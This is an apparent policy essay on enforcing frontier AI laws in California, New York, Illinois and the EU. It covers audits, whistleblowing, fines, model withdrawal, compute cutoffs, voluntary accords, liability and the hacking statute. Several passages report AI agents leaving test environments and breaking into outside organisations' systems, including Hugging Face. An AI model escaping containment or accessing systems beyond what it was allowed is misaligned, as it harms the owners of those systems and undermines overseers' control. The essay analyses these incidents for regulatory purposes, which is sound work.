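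Two California bills introduced in 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers get some protection from injury lawsuits. That would give developers a strong reason to seek certification and to prefer the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. This would make bad auditors easier to identify, but it would not require anyone to hire a good one. California still had no audit requirement when Davis Wright Tremaine compared the three states' laws in July 2026. Singer and colleagues concluded in November that the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

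### Employees who speak up

Engineers can help enforce these duties because they may see a test cancelled or an incident hidden on the day it happens, while an auditor visits once a year. SB 53 lets certain employees sue a frontier developer that punishes them for reporting catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who noticed agents leaving a test environment might therefore have no protection under this law.

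In Illinois, a large developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and send its officers and directors a summary every quarter. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that employees can use a hotline run by the state's attorney general. The quarterly summaries could matter because directors who have received one can't later claim they weren't told.

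By contrast, New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, although National Law Review reported that an earlier version banned retaliation. Yet in September 2026 the state's attorney general urged AI workers to report "dangerous and potentially illegal activity", according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The state's general labour law gives those workers some protection. Restoring the ban on retaliation would cost the state almost nothing and would help most with breaches that leave no trace outside the company.

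### How much can a breach cost?

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives the same figures for Illinois. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million.

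A company deciding whether to break a rule might compare what it would save with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of detection × size of the fine

The table assumes that regulators detect one breach in ten and always impose the maximum.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $20 billion turnover | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California; New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | $100,000 |
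| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 0.015% | $300,000 |
| New York's 2025 version, first violation | $10 million | 0.05% | $1 million |
| EU | $600 million | 3% | $60 million |

The company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Suppose outside testing would delay a launch by a week and cost the company 1% of that week's revenue, or about $3.8 million. Skipping the tests would then save more than California's maximum fine. That fine would not deter the company even if the state detected every breach, but the EU's maximum would deter it even if the Commission detected only one breach in 150.

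This model leaves out a lot. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and New York must take the severity of the violation into account. If a court counted each incident as a separate violation, a developer that hid 50 incidents could owe up to $50 million in California and $148 million in New York. A company that keeps breaking the rules is also more likely to get caught. If each breach has an independent one-in-ten chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of ten breaches is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

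Damage to its reputation would probably hurt a developer more than any of the state fines. A bank or hospital may drop a developer after an official finding that it lied about safety, and people suing the developer can use that finding. But the threat of reputational damage works only for breaches that customers hear about and care about, so a late quarterly summary is unlikely to lose a developer any contracts.

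The penalties in the California and New York laws apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

State fines should be a share of revenue, as in the EU, if they are to influence large companies. Larger fines could make companies hide more, so lawmakers should reserve the highest fines for concealment and false statements and set lower ones for late reports. For now, states that act against AI companies mostly use older laws. Legal 500 reports that a few states have sued or are considering suing over agents that broke into other organisations' websites, generally under consumer protection law.

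### Taking a model off the market

The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Such an order can be effective, as Italy's data protection authority showed under a different law in March 2023. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had added privacy notices and an age check.

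California's and New York's frontier laws contain no equivalent power. California's panel of experts recommended an emergency shutdown power in November, but the legislature would have to create it. Withdrawal also doesn't affect published weights or a model that a developer uses only internally.

### Cutting off computing power

Ordering cloud providers to stop serving a developer could affect some models that a withdrawal order cannot. It would halt a training run on rented chips, shut down a model that the developer hosts on them and stop agents that are attacking someone from rented machines. It would not affect a developer that owns its data centres, or copies of the weights stored elsewhere.

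It would also be by far the harshest penalty. The company with $20 billion in turnover takes in about $55 million a day, so if the order shut down all its services, the lost revenue would exceed the EU's maximum fine after 11 days. Innocent customers such as the hospital would lose their services too. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, which then spent about a month offline.

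A regulator could limit the damage by acting in stages. It could first stop new training, then the developer's internal agents, and the public service only as a last resort. To make this possible, the law could require large developers to keep training, internal use and customer services in separate accounts, which would cost little to arrange in advance.

Except during an attack, a regulator should issue the order, not the provider. The regulator should give written reasons, and a court should review the order within days.

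A dispute between Anthropic and the US government shows why court review and narrow grounds matter. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the department formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, ordered its products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. A divided appeals court upheld the decision, although the majority had "no reason to doubt" that the company had "noble intentions". Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. It accepts that the department can choose another supplier but objects to being labelled a supply-chain risk. LawAI argues that Congress wrote the statute behind that label to deal with covert sabotage.

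A government with a loosely worded power to cut off a company's computing could use it in a similar dispute, with much worse consequences for the company. A safety law should therefore list the grounds for a cutoff, such as an attack in progress or continued training in defiance of an order.

### Promises at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The president called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is not legally enforceable.

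The accord and the Illinois law both call for outside auditors. A large developer that refuses to hire an auditor will face a fine in Illinois, while a company that ignores the accord faces only embarrassment and the president's displeasure. That displeasure may matter, because the government buys AI and controls chip exports. When the government was finishing a scheme for reviewing models before release, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear whether the scheme was truly voluntary. Informal pressure is a poor substitute for law, because officials can apply it unevenly and a company has no ruling to appeal.

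Companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. The scores depend on what companies made public, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The low scores therefore show that outsiders can't confirm that companies kept these promises, but they don't show that companies broke them.

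Google promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its safety assessments, but it published its first safety document on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. Google called that first release experimental. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. The company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is a good argument for binding rules, because a company that keeps such a promise alone can lose business to rivals that never made it.

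A voluntary promise can become binding indirectly. If a large developer writes the accord's terms into its published safety framework, New York can fine it for not following them. Negligence law can have a similar effect. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts may use voluntary standards to decide what counts as reasonable care. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still held that going without one was a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A developer that ignored a cheap precaution in the accord could lose a lawsuit for the same reason, even if its competitors had ignored it too.

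### Could lawsuits replace fixed duties?

Liability's main advantage over fixed duties is that it can cover harms that no rule covers. Suits over agents that break into computers would most likely allege negligence, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026), and each incident makes it easier to argue that the next break-in was foreseeable. A developer whose agents escaped from a test in early 2025 could say that nobody expected it, but the same claim would be much less convincing after the breaches of 2026.

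The New York and Illinois laws do not let private parties sue over violations. New York's law preserves other claims, so an injured person can still sue for negligence and point to the developer's published framework as evidence of what it knew it should do.

Liability works badly when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million a year. Liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention, even if $200 million would remove most of the risk. A duty to test, by contrast, applies regardless of the company's assets.

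Bankruptcy can also limit what victims receive after smaller harms. Character Technologies, which faced a wrongful-death suit over its chatbot platform in 2024, was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. Whatever caused the bankruptcy, people with unpaid claims against the company will have to compete with its other creditors.

Compulsory insurance would help. If the developer in the example had to carry $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addresses a similar problem in American nuclear power by capping the industry's liability at the amount of insurance available. Kierans and colleagues suggest that AI developers might accept strict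 safety documentation in return for such a cap. They acknowledge that a cap doesn't reduce the harm itself. It would also leave victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above the cap, so it makes sense only if the safety conditions are demanding.

Nuclear operators are also liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's poor security made it possible. The same rule would suit stolen model weights, because the thief will usually be beyond the reach of the courts and only the developer could have protected the weights.

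Europe has done less to make suing easier. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, which leaves claimants with the revised rules on defective products and each country's own negligence law. Liability is a useful addition to fixed duties because it compensates victims and covers harms those duties didn't anticipate. It can't replace testing and reporting, which should produce information before anyone has a reason to sue.

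### Is it hacking if an agent does it?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. Above the Law summarises the crime as knowingly or intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation, with a harmful result such as data theft or damage. The law requires neither malice nor profit. After the breaches of July 2026, several law firms asked whether it could apply to developers, for example in *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

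The breaches look like hacking in every respect except intent. Alston & Bird (2026) point out that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime. But Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that the statute requires intent, and OpenAI told its agents to attack a practice target, not Hugging Face. A company's intent normally comes from someone who works for it. A court would have to find an employee who meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, or decide that an agent's own aims can count as the company's, which would be a large step.

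The Act would be easier to apply to a company that deliberately sends its agent to a site that has refused it entry. In March 2026 a federal district court issued an injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity intended its agent to enter the accounts, so the court did not face the problem that the July breaches raise.

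A developer also has less excuse for a break-in the more it knows about the risk. Suppose one test run in 50 reaches an outside system. If the developer does 100 more runs without fixing the leak, the chance that at least one reaches an outside system is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The developer could then hardly claim that a break-in was unexpected, even if it didn't want one.

LawAI thinks there is a "colorable", or legally plausible, argument for applying the Act as it stands, and wants prosecutors to test it. It also wants Congress to amend the Act to cover developers and deployers that recklessly cause unauthorised access through agents. Amending the Act seems better. Prosecutors have stretched this law before, as when they brought 13 felony charges against Aaron Swartz, an activist who had downloaded academic articles in bulk. Stretching it again could criminalise evaluators who took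 proper precautions but had an accident. A recklessness standard would spare them and still cover the developer that ignored the leak.

Even an amended Act would apply only to computer intrusions. It would not require anyone to test a model for knowledge of weapons or to report a theft of its weights.

### Who will read the reports?

New York has created more enforcement capacity than the other states. Besides the DIGIT office, it has ASSET, a new unit in the attorney general's office that James announced in November in *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (2026). The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It was still hiring lawyers in late November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a research centre at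 Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks.

The amount of paperwork should be manageable. If 10 large developers each file a framework, four quarterly summaries and three release reports a year, the office will receive 80 documents. At two weeks per document, that is work for three or four people. Repeating the developers' most important tests, however, would take about 33 people by the earlier estimate. Regulators will therefore struggle to detect tests that were too easy, although they will soon be able to tell when a document is missing.

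New York's office should be able to afford enough staff, because large developers pay its costs. A staff of 40 at $250,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or $1 million for each of 10 developers. It will be harder to recruit people who could earn several times as much at the companies they would regulate, though the UK's AI Security Institute has managed it. California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with fires and earthquakes, has made a start by hiring Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*.

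The states could also pool their work, since the same few companies will send similar documents to three of them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests exchanging confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Sharing is especially useful because New York exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, so university researchers and journalists can't catch mistakes that a small office misses, but another state's engineers could.
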